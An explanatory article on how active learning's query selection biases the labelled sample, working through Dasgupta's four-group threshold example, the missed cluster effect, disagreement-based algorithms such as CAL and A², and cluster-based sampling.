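# Sampling bias in active learning and how importance weighting corrects it

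## Active learning and the data it leaves behind

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which the learning algorithm chooses which examples people label. An example might be a photograph, a news story or the description of a molecule. Its label is the answer the algorithm should learn to give, such as what the photograph shows, what the story is about or whether the molecule binds to a certain target. An active learner starts with many unlabelled examples, selects a few to be labelled, and uses those labels to decide which examples to select next. When this works well, it reaches the same accuracy with fewer labels. But the labelled examples stop resembling the data on which the finished system will work. This mismatch, known as sampling bias, can leave the learner with the wrong classifier no matter how many labels it gets. One standard remedy is importance weighting, which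 gives a labelled example more weight the less likely the learner was to select it.

Active learning is useful because speech, images and text are easy to collect, while labelling them usually takes somebody's time. There are exceptions, such as the spam that people flag in their own inboxes for free. But Settles (2009) notes in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that marking the individual phonemes in a recording for speech recognition can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of talk. ImageNet, a collection of roughly 15 million labelled photographs that did much to launch modern image recognition, took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years, according to Zhu (2023) in *Interactive Machine Learning*.

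Labelling data still costs money, even with large language models. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters now advertise $400 an hour to attorneys who will teach and grade AI models. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on language processing. Of the 138 respondents who had ever run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that it remains a limiting factor, and only 30% thought that synthetic data from generative models was a workable substitute for their own tasks. The survey closed in January 2025, so opinion on synthetic data may well have shifted since. It also relied on personal emails to 601 people who had written active-learning papers, who are not a random sample of the field.

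Suppose there are 100,000 news stories and money to label 500 of them. A passive learner picks 500 stories at random, has people label them, and trains on the result. A semisupervised learner also picks at random, but uses the way the other 99,500 stories cluster to narrow its choice of classifier. An active learner picks the 500 deliberately, a few at a time.

Random sampling can work poorly when the class of interest is rare. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered a topic that covers one story in a thousand. About 60% of the time, a random sample of 500 stories will contain none on that topic, so a classifier can't be trained to recognise it.

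### Stream and pool

A query is a request for the label of one example, and there are two common settings for making queries. In the stream setting, examples arrive one at a time, and the learner must decide immediately whether to query each one. In the pool setting, the learner has a fixed set of unlabelled examples and can rank them all before choosing which to query. Applied work mostly uses pools. Streams suit devices with little memory, as Settles points out, and are convenient for proving theorems.

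A learner could also invent examples and request labels for them. Settles reports that when Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the invented images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol, and the human labellers could not identify them. Stream-based and pool-based learning avoid this problem by using only real examples.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) formalises the pool setting in a typical way. The small initial labelled set, the pool, and the test set all come from the same population, so any later mismatch comes from the learner's choice of which points to label.

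### What the learner is trying to minimise

Explaining what "wrong classifier" means requires some definitions from statistical learning theory. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives a readable account of the framework.

Each example x has a label y. A classifier h is a rule that assigns a label h(x) to every x. The learner chooses h from a hypothesis class H, a set of classifiers fixed in advance, such as all straight lines that split a plane in two. An unknown probability distribution P over pairs (x, y) describes the population on which people will use the classifier.

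A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when h(x) differs from y and 0 when they agree. The population risk of a classifier is its expected loss over the whole population:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

With the 0-1 loss, the population risk of h is the fraction of the population that h gets wrong. The best classifier in the class, written h*, is the one with the smallest population risk.

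Nobody can compute R(h), because nobody knows P. What the learner can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on n labelled examples:

R̂(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)].

If the n examples are independent random draws from P, each term in the sum has expected value R(h), so the average does too. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of the population will make about 100 mistakes on 1,000 random examples, give or take ten or so, and the relative error shrinks as n grows. In ordinary machine learning, this is the main reason to expect a classifier that does well on the training set to do well elsewhere.

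The learner compares many classifiers and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes, which might just have been lucky, so the error estimates have to be good for the whole class at once. With enough random examples they will be, provided that the class is not too rich. Technically, it must have finite VC dimension (there is a largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way). The learner is then consistent, meaning that as data and labels grow without limit, what it returns converges to the best classifier in the class. Consistency requires only finding the best classifier in H in the limit, however mediocre it is, so a learner that lacks it has a serious defect.

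The difficulty of the problem depends heavily on how accurate h* is. In the separable case, h* makes no mistakes. The agnostic setting drops that assumption, which is realistic because labels can be noisy or inherently uncertain, and H can be too simple. For example, people who sort email by hand sometimes mark a good message as spam. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any rule that guesses sex from height alone will be wrong about at least 40% of people of that height. Even with clean labels, h* will make mistakes if the true boundary is curved and H contains only straight lines.

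In the separable case, where a perfect classifier exists, a single mistake rules a candidate out for good, wherever the labelled example came from. In the agnostic case, every candidate makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare how many each one makes, and the result depends on which examples are in the labelled set.

### The query loop

Researchers have proposed a great many rules for choosing queries. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, observes that most of them fit one pattern:

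1. Pick a few points from the pool at random and get their labels.
2. Fit a classifier to all the labels so far.
3. Query the unlabelled point that the current classifier is least sure about.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out.

Lewis and Gale introduced this form of step 3 as uncertainty sampling. If the classifier outputs a probability that an example belongs to the class, the learner queries the example whose probability is nearest to 0.5. If the classifier is a line dividing the points, the learner queries the point closest to the line. In practice, the learner often queries a small batch each round, because refitting after every label is slow.

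Settles illustrates the appeal of active learning with a toy problem of 400 points in two overlapping clouds, one per class. A dividing line fitted to 30 randomly chosen labels classified 70% of the remaining points correctly, while a line fitted to 30 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling classified 90% correctly. Most of the randomly chosen points were deep inside one cloud or the other, where almost any sensible line gives the right answer, so their labels did little to help place the line.

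Lewis and Gale's own 1994 experiment was far larger, with 319,463 news headlines and ten rare topics. For each topic, the learner began with three headlines known to belong to it, then queried four more per round for 249 rounds, for a total of 999 labels. In most cases, the resulting classifier performed as well as one trained on 100,000 or more randomly sampled labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of active learning. On six of the ten topics, the 999 labels also gave better results than the complete training set, which should not happen if a classifier makes good use of its data. Lewis and Gale acknowledged this and blamed the way their simple classifier selected words.

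Recent gains tend to be smaller. *Stable AGN/SFG classification with minimal labels* (2026) applies the loop to telling galaxies with an active black hole at the centre from galaxies that are only forming stars. With 100 labels, querying uncertain sources had an average F1 score of 0.928 over 1,000 runs, compared with 0.899 for random sampling. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are right, and has a maximum of 1. A version with a fixed selection of labels and no querying loop scored 0.916, so it achieved more than half of the improvement over random sampling.

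Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* that active learning gave a lift of only 1–4% over random sampling, compared with up to 60% from data augmentation (making altered copies of labelled examples) and semi-supervised training. Active learning still added something on top of strong versions of those techniques, so they recommend it as a last step. People who use active learning still mostly choose uncertainty sampling, an old method that was dominant among the 33 recent annotation projects Romberg and colleagues collected.

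### Searching for a threshold

The practical gains from active learning are often modest, but the theoretical gains can be enormous, and a small example shows why. Suppose each x is a number and each classifier in the hypothesis class has a threshold w, labeling x "+" if it is at least w and "−" if it is below w. Assume the data are separable, so some threshold labels every x correctly. The goal is a classifier with population risk of at most ε.

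A passive learner labels n random points. When the points are sorted, all the minuses come before all the pluses, and the true threshold lies between the last minus and the first plus. That gap holds roughly 1/n of the population, so the learner needs about 1/ε labels to shrink it to ε.

An active learner collects the same 1/ε points but leaves them unlabelled, which takes almost no effort. It first queries the median point. If the answer is "+", the threshold must be at or below the median, so every point above it is also "+" and needs no query. The learner then queries the point at the 25th percentile. If the answer at the median is "−", it queries the 75th instead. Each answer halves the range where the threshold can lie, and after about log₂(1/ε) answers the learner has narrowed it to the gap between two neighbouring points. For ε of one in a million, the passive learner needs about a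 million labels and the active learner about twenty.

Savings on this scale are not typical. Zhu notes that exponential gains over passive learning generally appear only for fairly simple hypothesis classes and under favourable assumptions about noise. However, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that even in the agnostic setting, the leading term in the number of queries needed is always smaller than its passive counterpart. It is smaller by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best classifier in the class, so the saving grows as that error rate falls. Achieving this saving requires a purpose-built algorithm, and the plain query loop has no such guarantee.

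### What the labelled set looks like afterwards

The binary search labels twenty points. After the first ten labels, the interval still in doubt holds about 0.1% of the population, and all ten remaining queries fall inside it, so half of the labelled set comes from that interval.

A classifier whose threshold sits at the lower edge of that stretch is wrong on at most 0.1% of the population. But it predicts "+" everywhere inside the stretch, so if five of the last ten labels were "−", it is wrong on five of the twenty labelled points. Its empirical risk is then 25%, at least 250 times the population risk it is supposed to estimate.

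The lopsided sample does not harm the binary search because the problem is separable. The right threshold makes no mistakes on any sample, so the learner never has to compare two imperfect classifiers to find which makes fewer. In the agnostic setting it does have to make that comparison, and a labelled set like this one is a poor basis for it.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf list independent sampling among the basic assumptions of statistical learning theory and call it a rather strong one. They mention active learning as an area where researchers try to relax it, and give drug discovery as an example of a field that violates it, because testing a compound is expensive and chemists have hand-picked the few compounds with known labels. In active learning, the query loop satisfies the assumption only in step 1. After that, every query depends on the answers to earlier ones, and the training set,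 in Dasgupta's words, "looks less and less like P". In 1994, Lewis and Gale wanted to estimate how good their classifier was, so that the person labelling would know when to stop, but found that this would take new methods because the labelled sample was not random.

Ordinary training relies on the guarantee that a low average loss on the labelled examples means a low loss on the population. That guarantee does not apply to examples collected by an active learning loop. There is no obvious reason to expect a classifier fitted to them to do well on other examples, or to expect that collecting more labels in the same way would help.

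## How choosing queries can lead to the wrong classifier

Dasgupta gives an example, small enough to check by hand, in which the query loop settles on a poor classifier and further labels do nothing to improve it. The data lie on a line in four groups:

| Group | Position on the line | Share of the population | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 0.5 | 45% | all − |
| B | 1 to 1.5 | 5% | all + |
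| C | 3 to 7 | 5% | − below 5, + from 5 upwards |
| D | 9.5 to 10 | 45% | all + |

Dasgupta gives no coordinates, so the table uses one possible set that makes the example work. The hypothesis class contains the same thresholds as in the binary search. No threshold labels every point correctly, because the true labels switch three times along the line and a threshold's predictions can switch only once.

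The best threshold lies between A and B. It misclassifies only the left half of C, which holds 2.5% of the population. A threshold at 5 misclassifies all of B and nothing else, so its error is 5%. The query loop ends up at 5 unless the first few randomly labeled points happen to include one from B.

### How the learner gets stuck

A and D hold 90% of the population, so if the learner labels five random points, there is about a 55% chance that they all come from A and D, with at least one from each. Suppose that happens and the learner always puts its threshold halfway between the highest "−" and the lowest "+" it has seen.

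1. The highest "−" is somewhere in A and the lowest "+" is somewhere in D. Halfway between them is a point between 4.75 and 5.25, which is inside C.
2. The learner queries the point nearest its threshold, so the first query falls in C. Say the answer is "+". The threshold moves left, to halfway between that point and A, which puts it between 2.5 and 2.9. This is in the gap between B and C, but nearer to C, so the next query goes to the left edge of C and the answer is "−". (If the first answer is "−", the mirror image happens, and the next query goes to the right edge of C.)
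3. The learner now has a "−" and a "+" that both lie in C. Its threshold has to fall between them, so the nearest unlabelled point is in C as well. This remains true after every later answer, and the threshold closes in on 5.

From step 3 onwards, the learner does an efficient binary search. Every label it receives fits a threshold near 5, so its empirical risk is zero, while its population risk is 5%. It doesn't query B because B lies well to the left of the threshold, where the classifier predicts "−" with high confidence.

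Errors on the labelled set also rank the two thresholds in the wrong order. After 95 queries in C, roughly half of them labelled "−", the threshold at 5 makes no mistakes on the 100 labelled points, while the best threshold makes nearly 50.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, call this a statistical bias and separate it from overfitting. Overfitting arises because the learner picks its classifier using the same data that it then uses to judge it. Statistical bias is there even for a classifier that somebody fixed in advance: the average loss over actively chosen points has the wrong expected value. Minimising that average means minimising the wrong quantity, and having more data does not help. If the learner labels a fixed fraction of an ever larger pool, it still need not approach the best classifier. (The same authors find that in large neural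 networks this bias can be useful.)

With a finite pool, the learner can eventually find the right threshold, but only after it has used up the points in C. In a pool of 100,000 points, C holds about 5,000. After labelling all of them, the learner would turn to B, whose nearest edge is closer to 5 than D's is. It would then need about 2,500 labels from B to outnumber the "−" labels from the left half of C, at which point the threshold would jump to the right place. The total is about 7,500 labels, whereas a few hundred random ones would usually have been enough.

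### A region without queries and a class that is too simple

The learner in the example failed because it never queried B and the hypothesis class could not fit all four groups. Neither problem alone would have caused the failure.

If B's true labels were "−", the learner would make the same queries and still ignore B, but the threshold at 5 would be perfect. The labels in C would be enough to classify B correctly, because any threshold that puts the left half of C on the "−" side also puts everything further left there. If the labels stay as they are but the learner queries at random, it finds the best threshold in the class, though the class is still too simple. In a large random sample, the "+" labels from B outnumber the "−" labels from the left half of C by two to one, as they do in the population.

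A richer class does not fully solve the problem either. Suppose the class contained every rule that switches up to three times along the line. One of those rules is perfect, but a single switch at 5 also fits every label the loop has collected, and a learner that keeps only one fitted classifier may well keep that one. Having the right classifier in the class helps only if the labels from the queried region determine the correct labels elsewhere, or if the learner keeps track of the other classifiers that fit its labels.

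Some theoretical work rules out unqueried regions by assumption. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) bounds a classifier's population risk by the sum of four terms: its empirical risk, the distance between the query distribution and the population, the complexity of the class, and a term that shrinks as labels accumulate. The paper assumes that every region with a positive share of the population has, from some point on, a positive chance of being queried. The learner in the four-group example violates this assumption because its chance of querying B is zero. Its empirical risk is zero, so the distance term must account for much of the bound, and more labels from C will not reduce that term.

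Sending a few queries to random places satisfies the assumption but doesn't fix the example. If 10% of the queries are random, then about 100 of 1,000 labels are random, and about five of those come from B. The other 900 come from C, and roughly 450 of them are "−" labels that count against the best threshold. The five labels from B are too few to offset these 450, so the threshold stays near 5. B's share of the labels is far smaller than its share of the population, and importance weights correct this imbalance.

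### Does a Bayesian learner need to worry?

There is an old argument that a Bayesian learner can ignore all this. Such a learner begins with a prior distribution over the parameters θ of a statistical model and updates it as labels arrive. MacKay, who wrote *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* in 1992, appealed to the likelihood principle: given a model, the likelihood of the data contains all the evidence, however somebody came to collect them. The algebra is short. After n queries,

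p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) · ∏ p(xᵢ | earlier data).

The last product describes how the learner chose its queries. Each choice depends on θ only through the earlier data, so the product is the same for every θ and cancels. Two people with the same prior and the same labelled examples therefore reach the same conclusion, even if one chose the examples by uncertainty sampling and the other drew them at random.

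In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), Farquhar replies that the principle is controversial, and that applying it here presumes a well-specified model, meaning that some value of θ gives the true distribution of labels. MacKay's criteria for choosing data likewise all assume that the hypothesis space is correct, and he concedes in his abstract that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

 

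A formula shows why the reply matters. If the queries follow a distribution q, then with enough labels the Bayesian learner typically settles on the θ that minimises

∫ D(f(x) ‖ m(x, θ)) q(x) dx,

where f(x) is the true distribution of labels at x, m(x, θ) is the model's prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the truth. If some θ makes D zero at every x, that θ minimises the integral whatever q is, and q only has to cover enough points to single it out. If no θ does, the learner has to accept errors at some points to avoid them at others, and q decides which errors count most.

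In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference with data that follow y = x² plus noise. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model has a single unknown, β. A learner that always queries the point expected to be most informative about β will choose x = 1 every time, because β has its largest effect there.

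With the correct model, y = βx², the learner finds β = 1 and predicts correctly everywhere, even though it queried only one value of x. With the wrong model, y = βx, the same queries also give β = 1, but the best line of that form has β = 0.75. Ignoring noise, the best line's mean squared error is 0.0125, while the learner's is 0.033, nearly three times as much.

In simulations of linear regression, Sloman and colleagues found that the bias depends on misspecification. It is larger when the model is worse and smaller when the model assumes noisier observations. They found the same pattern in a simulated experiment on people's preferences, where the model was not linear. In the regression case, the best queries do not depend on the answers, so an experimenter could list them all before collecting any data. The bias still appears, so unrepresentative points and a wrong model are enough to cause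 it, even without a feedback loop between labels and queries.

### The missed cluster effect

Dasgupta expected the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where there are more regions in which a group like B could go unnoticed. Text classification is a good task for checking this, because a classifier may use thousands of word counts, and documents on one topic can have quite different vocabularies.

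Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (2007), named the problem the missed cluster effect. If the relevant documents form several clusters, uncertainty sampling can concentrate on the boundary of the clusters it has already found and miss the rest. In their earlier work on the Reuters news collection, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning.

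The 2007 experiments used linear classifiers on 43 Reuters categories, starting each with five relevant and five irrelevant documents and running 200 rounds of uncertainty sampling. In the category GVIO, which covers war and civil war, the actively trained classifier had a recall of 54%, the share of relevant documents it found, while a classifier trained on all the labels reached 77%. The actively trained classifier's precision, the share of the documents it marked relevant that really were, was 83%, so somebody who checked only those documents would have thought it was doing well.

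A large part of the gap between 54% and 77% came from which documents the learner queried, though some of it could reflect having fewer labels. Velipasaoglu and colleagues also ran a version that, after round 50, queried only documents containing at least one of ten characteristic terms. At that round, the restricted set for GVIO was about 15 times as rich in relevant documents as the unlabelled pool, and the classifier was wrongly rejecting most of those relevant documents. With the same 200 rounds, recall rose to about 69%. GVIO was a favourable case, since the average relative gain in recall across all 43 categories was 5.1%, and the rarest categories gained nothing.

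The Reuters result also differs somewhat from the four-group example. Linear classifiers could reach 77% recall on GVIO, so the main problem was the region the learner hadn't queried rather than the limits of the linear class. The 200 rounds show that a learner with a realistic budget can run out of labels before it finds what it has missed, though they don't show what would happen with unlimited labels.

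The same bias makes the failure hard to notice. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, considered organisations that can deploy a classifier only if it performs above some minimum. Such an organisation has to work out which categories are learnable. The actively chosen training set is a poor guide because, as with the four-group learner, a classifier can make no errors on its own labels and still be wrong about a whole group. Schütze and colleagues give evidence that no general and efficient method exists for reducing the bias and correctly identifying which classes the learner has learned, although they describe some scenarios in which active learning succeeds. A random test set would be unbiased, but on a rare topic it would contain too few relevant stories to estimate recall.

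### Where uncertainty sampling converges in one dimension

Later work has asked whether uncertainty sampling converges, and if so, to what. In *Investigating the Consistency of Uncertainty Sampling in Deep Active Learning*, Penzel, Reimers and colleagues (2021) analysed a very simple learner. Two equally common classes lie on a line, and the learner estimates the mean of each class from its labelled points. It puts its boundary halfway between the two means, queries a point exactly on that boundary, adds the point to the class given by its label, and repeats.

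Suppose each class has three labelled points and the estimated means are −1 and 1. The boundary is 0, so the learner queries 0. If the label names the upper class, that class's mean drops from 1 to 0.75 and the boundary moves to −0.125. The gap between the means has shrunk from 2 to 1.75. In general, a label for a class that already has n points multiplies the gap by

1 − 1/(2(n + 1)).

The learner's means can only move towards each other. Penzel and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero, using the fact that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The boundary therefore always converges to some point.

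That point need not be the best boundary. If the lower mean ever moves above the best boundary, the learner can never return to it, because both means then lie on the same side of it. A run of unlucky labels can cause this when the classes overlap. If they do not overlap, no point above the best boundary ever gets the lower class's label, so the lower mean cannot cross it, and the learner is consistent.

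In 1,000 simulated runs with overlapping bell curves, the chance that the learner could still reach the best boundary fell as it made more queries, and it fell further when the overlap was larger. In a second set of 10,000 runs, uncertainty sampling was slightly better than random sampling for the first few queries and then worse. Drawing from a pool of 25,000 points instead of generating points on demand made almost no difference.

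Here the bell curves were exactly what the learner assumed, and there was no hidden group, so MacKay's argument suggests that a correct model should have prevented the failure. The estimator is the likely cause. A class mean is a sensible estimate if the labelled points are random draws from the class, but this learner chose points on its own boundary. MacKay's cancellation works for a model of the label given x. It does not work for a learner that also models where the x values come from but doesn't account for having chosen them itself. Penzel and colleagues argue that their setting is close to logistic regression, which models only the probability of the label, and to the last layer of a deep network, but their proof does not cover either.

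The master's thesis *Sampling settings in active learning for investigating inconsistency* (Li, 2020) simulates active learning with logistic regression. Li let the learner query the same point more than once so that it could continue indefinitely. The learner eventually alternated between the two points nearest its boundary, because adding a copy of one shifted the boundary towards the other.

Regularisation, the penalty that training puts on extreme parameter values, made the problem worse. In the usual formula, the penalty stays fixed while the total loss grows with every label, so the penalty has less and less influence. This is harmless with a large random sample, but with hundreds of copies of two points it makes the classifier far too confident. Li identifies this as one cause of inconsistency.

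Some versions of uncertainty sampling do converge under stronger conditions. In *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021), Raj and Bach proved a rate of convergence for a version with its own measure of uncertainty, both for classes that a linear boundary separates perfectly and for noisy labels. In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018), Mussmann and Liang proved that a two-stage version converges to the best weights. Their learner starts with a random sample that grows with the total budget, and later keeps a fixed share of its queries random. They also assume that labels near the best boundary do not, on average, pull the fitted weights away from it.

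The growing random sample would prevent the four-group learner's mistake. Five random labels miss B about 77% of the time, but 100 miss it less than 1% of the time, and with a few hundred the learner can usually see that B outweighs the left half of C. The first boundary then falls between A and B, so the selective queries start in the right place.

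## Avoiding the bias without weights

The four-group learner fitted a single threshold and relied on it everywhere, including in B, where it had no labels. A learner can avoid that mistake without weighting the labels by keeping track of its version space, the set of classifiers that the labels so far have not ruled out. Alternatively, it can divide the pool into clusters and pick queries at random within each cluster.

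### Querying where classifiers disagree

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) encountered the missing-region problem in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* when they trained a small neural network to recognise points inside either of two triangles. They first queried points where the network's output was neither clearly yes nor clearly no. In one run, the initial random sample contained no points inside the right-hand triangle, and after ten more rounds of queries the learner still hadn't found it. The output measured only that network's uncertainty, while other networks fitted the same labels equally well and gave different answers on the right-hand side.

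Their alternative, now nicknamed CAL after their initials, handles each point in the stream as follows:

1. If every classifier in the version space gives the point the same label, the learner makes no query, because it can infer the label.
2. If any two of them disagree, the learner queries the point and discards every classifier that got it wrong.

The disagreement region is the set of points on which at least two of the remaining classifiers disagree. If some classifier in the class is perfect and the labels are correct, the learner never discards that classifier, so any label that all the remaining classifiers agree on must be right. Each remaining classifier can therefore be wrong only inside the disagreement region, and its error is at most the region's share of the population.

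The learner can decide whether to query a point without listing the whole version space. Dasgupta describes training once with the new point labelled "+" and once with it labelled "−", and querying only if both runs find a classifier that fits all the labels.

CAL can save many labels even though it doesn't look for the most informative point. When learning a threshold, it queries a point only if that point is closer to the true threshold than every earlier point on the same side. The hundredth point on a side has a one in a hundred chance of being the closest so far, so queries soon become rare. If the threshold is in the middle of the population, CAL makes about 27 queries on average for a million points, compared with about 20 for binary search.

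### What one bad label can do

Suppose the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best threshold is 0.5, and an annotator mistakenly labels a point at 0.7 as "−". CAL discards every threshold up to and including 0.7. The remaining thresholds all label everything below 0.7 as "−", so CAL never queries there again and never sees the "+" labels between 0.5 and 0.7 that would reveal the mistake. It ends up with a threshold just above 0.7, which is wrong on 20% of the population.

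This can happen even when every label is correct, as in the four-group example. The best threshold there misclassifies the left half of C. If a point from the left half of C arrives before any point from B, CAL discards the best threshold and converges to 5. This happens one time in three, because B is twice as common as the left half of C.

*Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) points out that active learners tend to query noisy points, because the most informative points are often near the boundary between classes, where labels are least reliable. In the agnostic setting, a single error is therefore not enough reason to discard a classifier.

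### Keeping classifiers that are nearly the best

The A² algorithm (for "agnostic active") queries random points from the disagreement region and uses their labels to compute a lower and an upper bound on each remaining classifier's error there. It discards a classifier only if its lower bound is above the smallest upper bound of any remaining classifier. For example, if the smallest upper bound is 30%, a classifier with bounds of 25% and 35% stays, while one with bounds of 35% and 45% is discarded. Once the disagreement region has shrunk by half, the algorithm starts again with new queries from the remaining region.

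A² can ignore everything outside the disagreement region. If U is the region, the population risk of a classifier h splits into two parts:

R(h) = P(U) · (error of h inside U) + (1 − P(U)) · (error of h outside U).

All remaining classifiers make the same predictions outside U, so the second part is the same for each and only the first part affects which is best. A² can therefore sometimes find a nearly optimal classifier with fewer labels than it would take to measure that classifier's error rate.

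A year later, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, found a way to keep all the points in one training set. When a new point x arrives, their learner does the following:

1. It trains two classifiers, h₊, which must label x "+", and h₋, which must label x "−". Both must agree with every label the learner has inferred so far, and each makes as few mistakes as possible on the queried labels.
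2. If one of them has a higher empirical risk than the other by more than a slack Δ, the learner infers that x has the label given by the better one.
3. Otherwise, it queries x.

In effect, the version space now contains every classifier whose empirical risk is within Δ of the lowest. After n points, the slack is

Δ = β² + β · (√R̂(h₊) + √R̂(h₋)),

where β is roughly √(d log n / n) and d is the VC dimension of the class. This comes from a standard bound on how far error rates in a random sample can stray from those in the population. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the best classifier h* always stays within the slack and every inferred label is the one h* would give.

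Some inferred labels will be wrong, because h* itself makes mistakes. Suppose the learner has queried the labels of 100 points and inferred the labels of another 900, and that 20 of the inferred labels are wrong. Every survivor agrees with all 900 inferred labels, so each has made 20 mistakes that the learner doesn't count. A survivor with 30 recorded mistakes has made 50 in total, and one with 45 has made 65. The difference is 15 either way, so the ranking of the survivors is correct. Because the training set contains every point in the stream, with either a queried or an inferred label, no region is over-represented.

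### The four groups again

After a few labels from A and D, the version space still contains all the thresholds between those two groups. These thresholds disagree about B, so the learner queries points from B whenever they arrive. It also queries points from C, and B and C keep their population shares, so B outweighs the left half of C. After 1,000 points, the best threshold has made about 25 mistakes and the threshold at 5 has made about 50, a gap of about three standard errors, which would convince most people.

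The proved slack is much larger. With the four-group numbers in the formula and a 5% allowance for failure, the threshold at 5 stays in the version space until the learner has seen about 60,000 points. By then the learner has queried more than 6,000 of them, although a few hundred random labels would usually have been enough. Tighter bounds exist for thresholds, but Dasgupta warns that the bounds for most classes can be extremely loose. The version space then stays larger than it should, and the learner queries far too many points.

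To see what the method could do without this problem, Dasgupta ran a simulation that set the slack using the true best classifier, which a real learner wouldn't know. The data had ten dimensions and two bell-shaped classes, and the best linear boundary had an error of 5%. The learner queried fewer than 70 of 500 points, and after 50 queries its error was as low as passive learning's after about 500 labels. But it had no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%. Cohn and colleagues had anticipated this in 1994, noting that when the class of classifiers is complex, the survivors can disagree almost everywhere until the learner is already quite accurate, so selective querying may not help until it is no longer needed.

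### The disagreement coefficient

The number of labels these algorithms need depends on how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as the survivors get closer to h*. To measure this, let the distance between two classifiers be the share of the population on which they differ. Let Ball(h*, r) be the set of classifiers within distance r of h*, and let DIS(V) be the set of points on which some two classifiers in V disagree. The disagreement coefficient is

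θ = sup over r > 0 of P[DIS(Ball(h*, r))] / r.

For thresholds, Ball(h*, r) contains every threshold with at most a fraction r of the population between it and h*. These thresholds cover a fraction r of the population on each side of h*. Some of them label any given point in this range "+" and others label it "−", so the disagreement region contains a fraction 2r of the population, and θ = 2r/r = 2.

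Other classes can have much larger disagreement coefficients. Suppose each classifier labels an interval "+" and everything else "−", and the right interval covers a share w of an evenly spread population. Tosh's *Active learning* gives θ = max(1/w, 4), so an interval covering 1% of the population has a coefficient of 100. A tiny interval anywhere on the line differs from the right one on only slightly more than w of the population. Until the learner has ruled out classifiers at that distance, the remaining classifiers disagree about every point, so it has to query every point.

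Dasgupta and colleagues saw this initial phase in simulations with 10,000 points. When the correct interval covered 20% of the line and 10% of the labels were wrong, the learner made 2,141 queries. The early queries were scattered across the line, and the later ones gathered around the ends of the interval.

The coefficient θ gives a bound on the number of labels. In the separable case, after t points every surviving hypothesis is within about d log t / t of h*. The learner queries the next point only if it falls in the disagreement region, whose probability is at most θ times that distance. Adding up these probabilities gives about θd log(1/ε) labels to reach an error of ε, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. A passive learner needs about d/ε labels to reach the same error.

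In the agnostic setting, Hanneke, in *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning*, gave the first general bound for A², which grows with θ². Dasgupta and colleagues improved the dependence to θ. If ν is the error of h*, their algorithm gets within ε of it using about

θ · (d log²(1/ε) + dν²/ε²)

labels, compared with d/ε + dν/ε² for passive learning. When ν is much larger than ε, the active learner needs a fraction of about θν of the passive total. With thresholds and a best error of 5%, that is a tenth. The ν²/ε² part is unavoidable in the worst case, since for any class there are distributions on which every active learner needs about dν²/ε² labels.

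Researchers still use the coefficient to analyse CAL. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), for example, uses a version that considers only distances r greater than ε. But Katz-Samuels, Zhang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Improved Algorithms for Agnostic Pool-based Active Classification* that only worst-case lower bounds justified the coefficient, so other algorithms could do better on particular problems. Hanneke's recent algorithm removes the coefficient from the leading term. A large θ is therefore a reason to expect CAL and its descendants to perform poorly, though another active learner might not.

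### Querying at random within clusters

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) does not use version spaces. Its method starts with a tree of clusters built from the unlabelled pool. The whole pool is at the top, and each cluster divides into two smaller ones, down to single points. The learner chooses which cluster to query but picks the point within it at random, so the labels from a cluster are a random sample of that cluster.

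This lets the learner put limits on each cluster's mix of labels. If a share p of n labels from a cluster are "+", the true share is probably within about

1/n + √(p(1 − p)/n)

of p. (The version they prove uses larger constants.) Ten labels that are all "+" imply that at least 90% of the cluster is "+". Twenty labels split evenly give a range from about 34% to 66%.

Before splitting a cluster, the learner needs an admissible label for it. A label is admissible if the learner is confident that giving it to every point in the cluster would cause at most twice as many mistakes as any other label. With two classes, the lower end of the label's range must be above one third, so the even split of twenty labels just qualifies. The learner then splits the cluster if giving the smaller clusters their own labels would reduce the estimated number of mistakes. In this estimate, a label that isn't yet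 admissible for a smaller cluster counts as wrong on every point there, which stops the learner from splitting too early.

After a split, the learner can reuse the old labels, since a random point from a cluster is also a random point from whichever half it falls in. This works only if the labels don't influence how the tree divides the data. If the learner could draw a cluster around five "+" points it had already seen, that cluster would look purer than it was.

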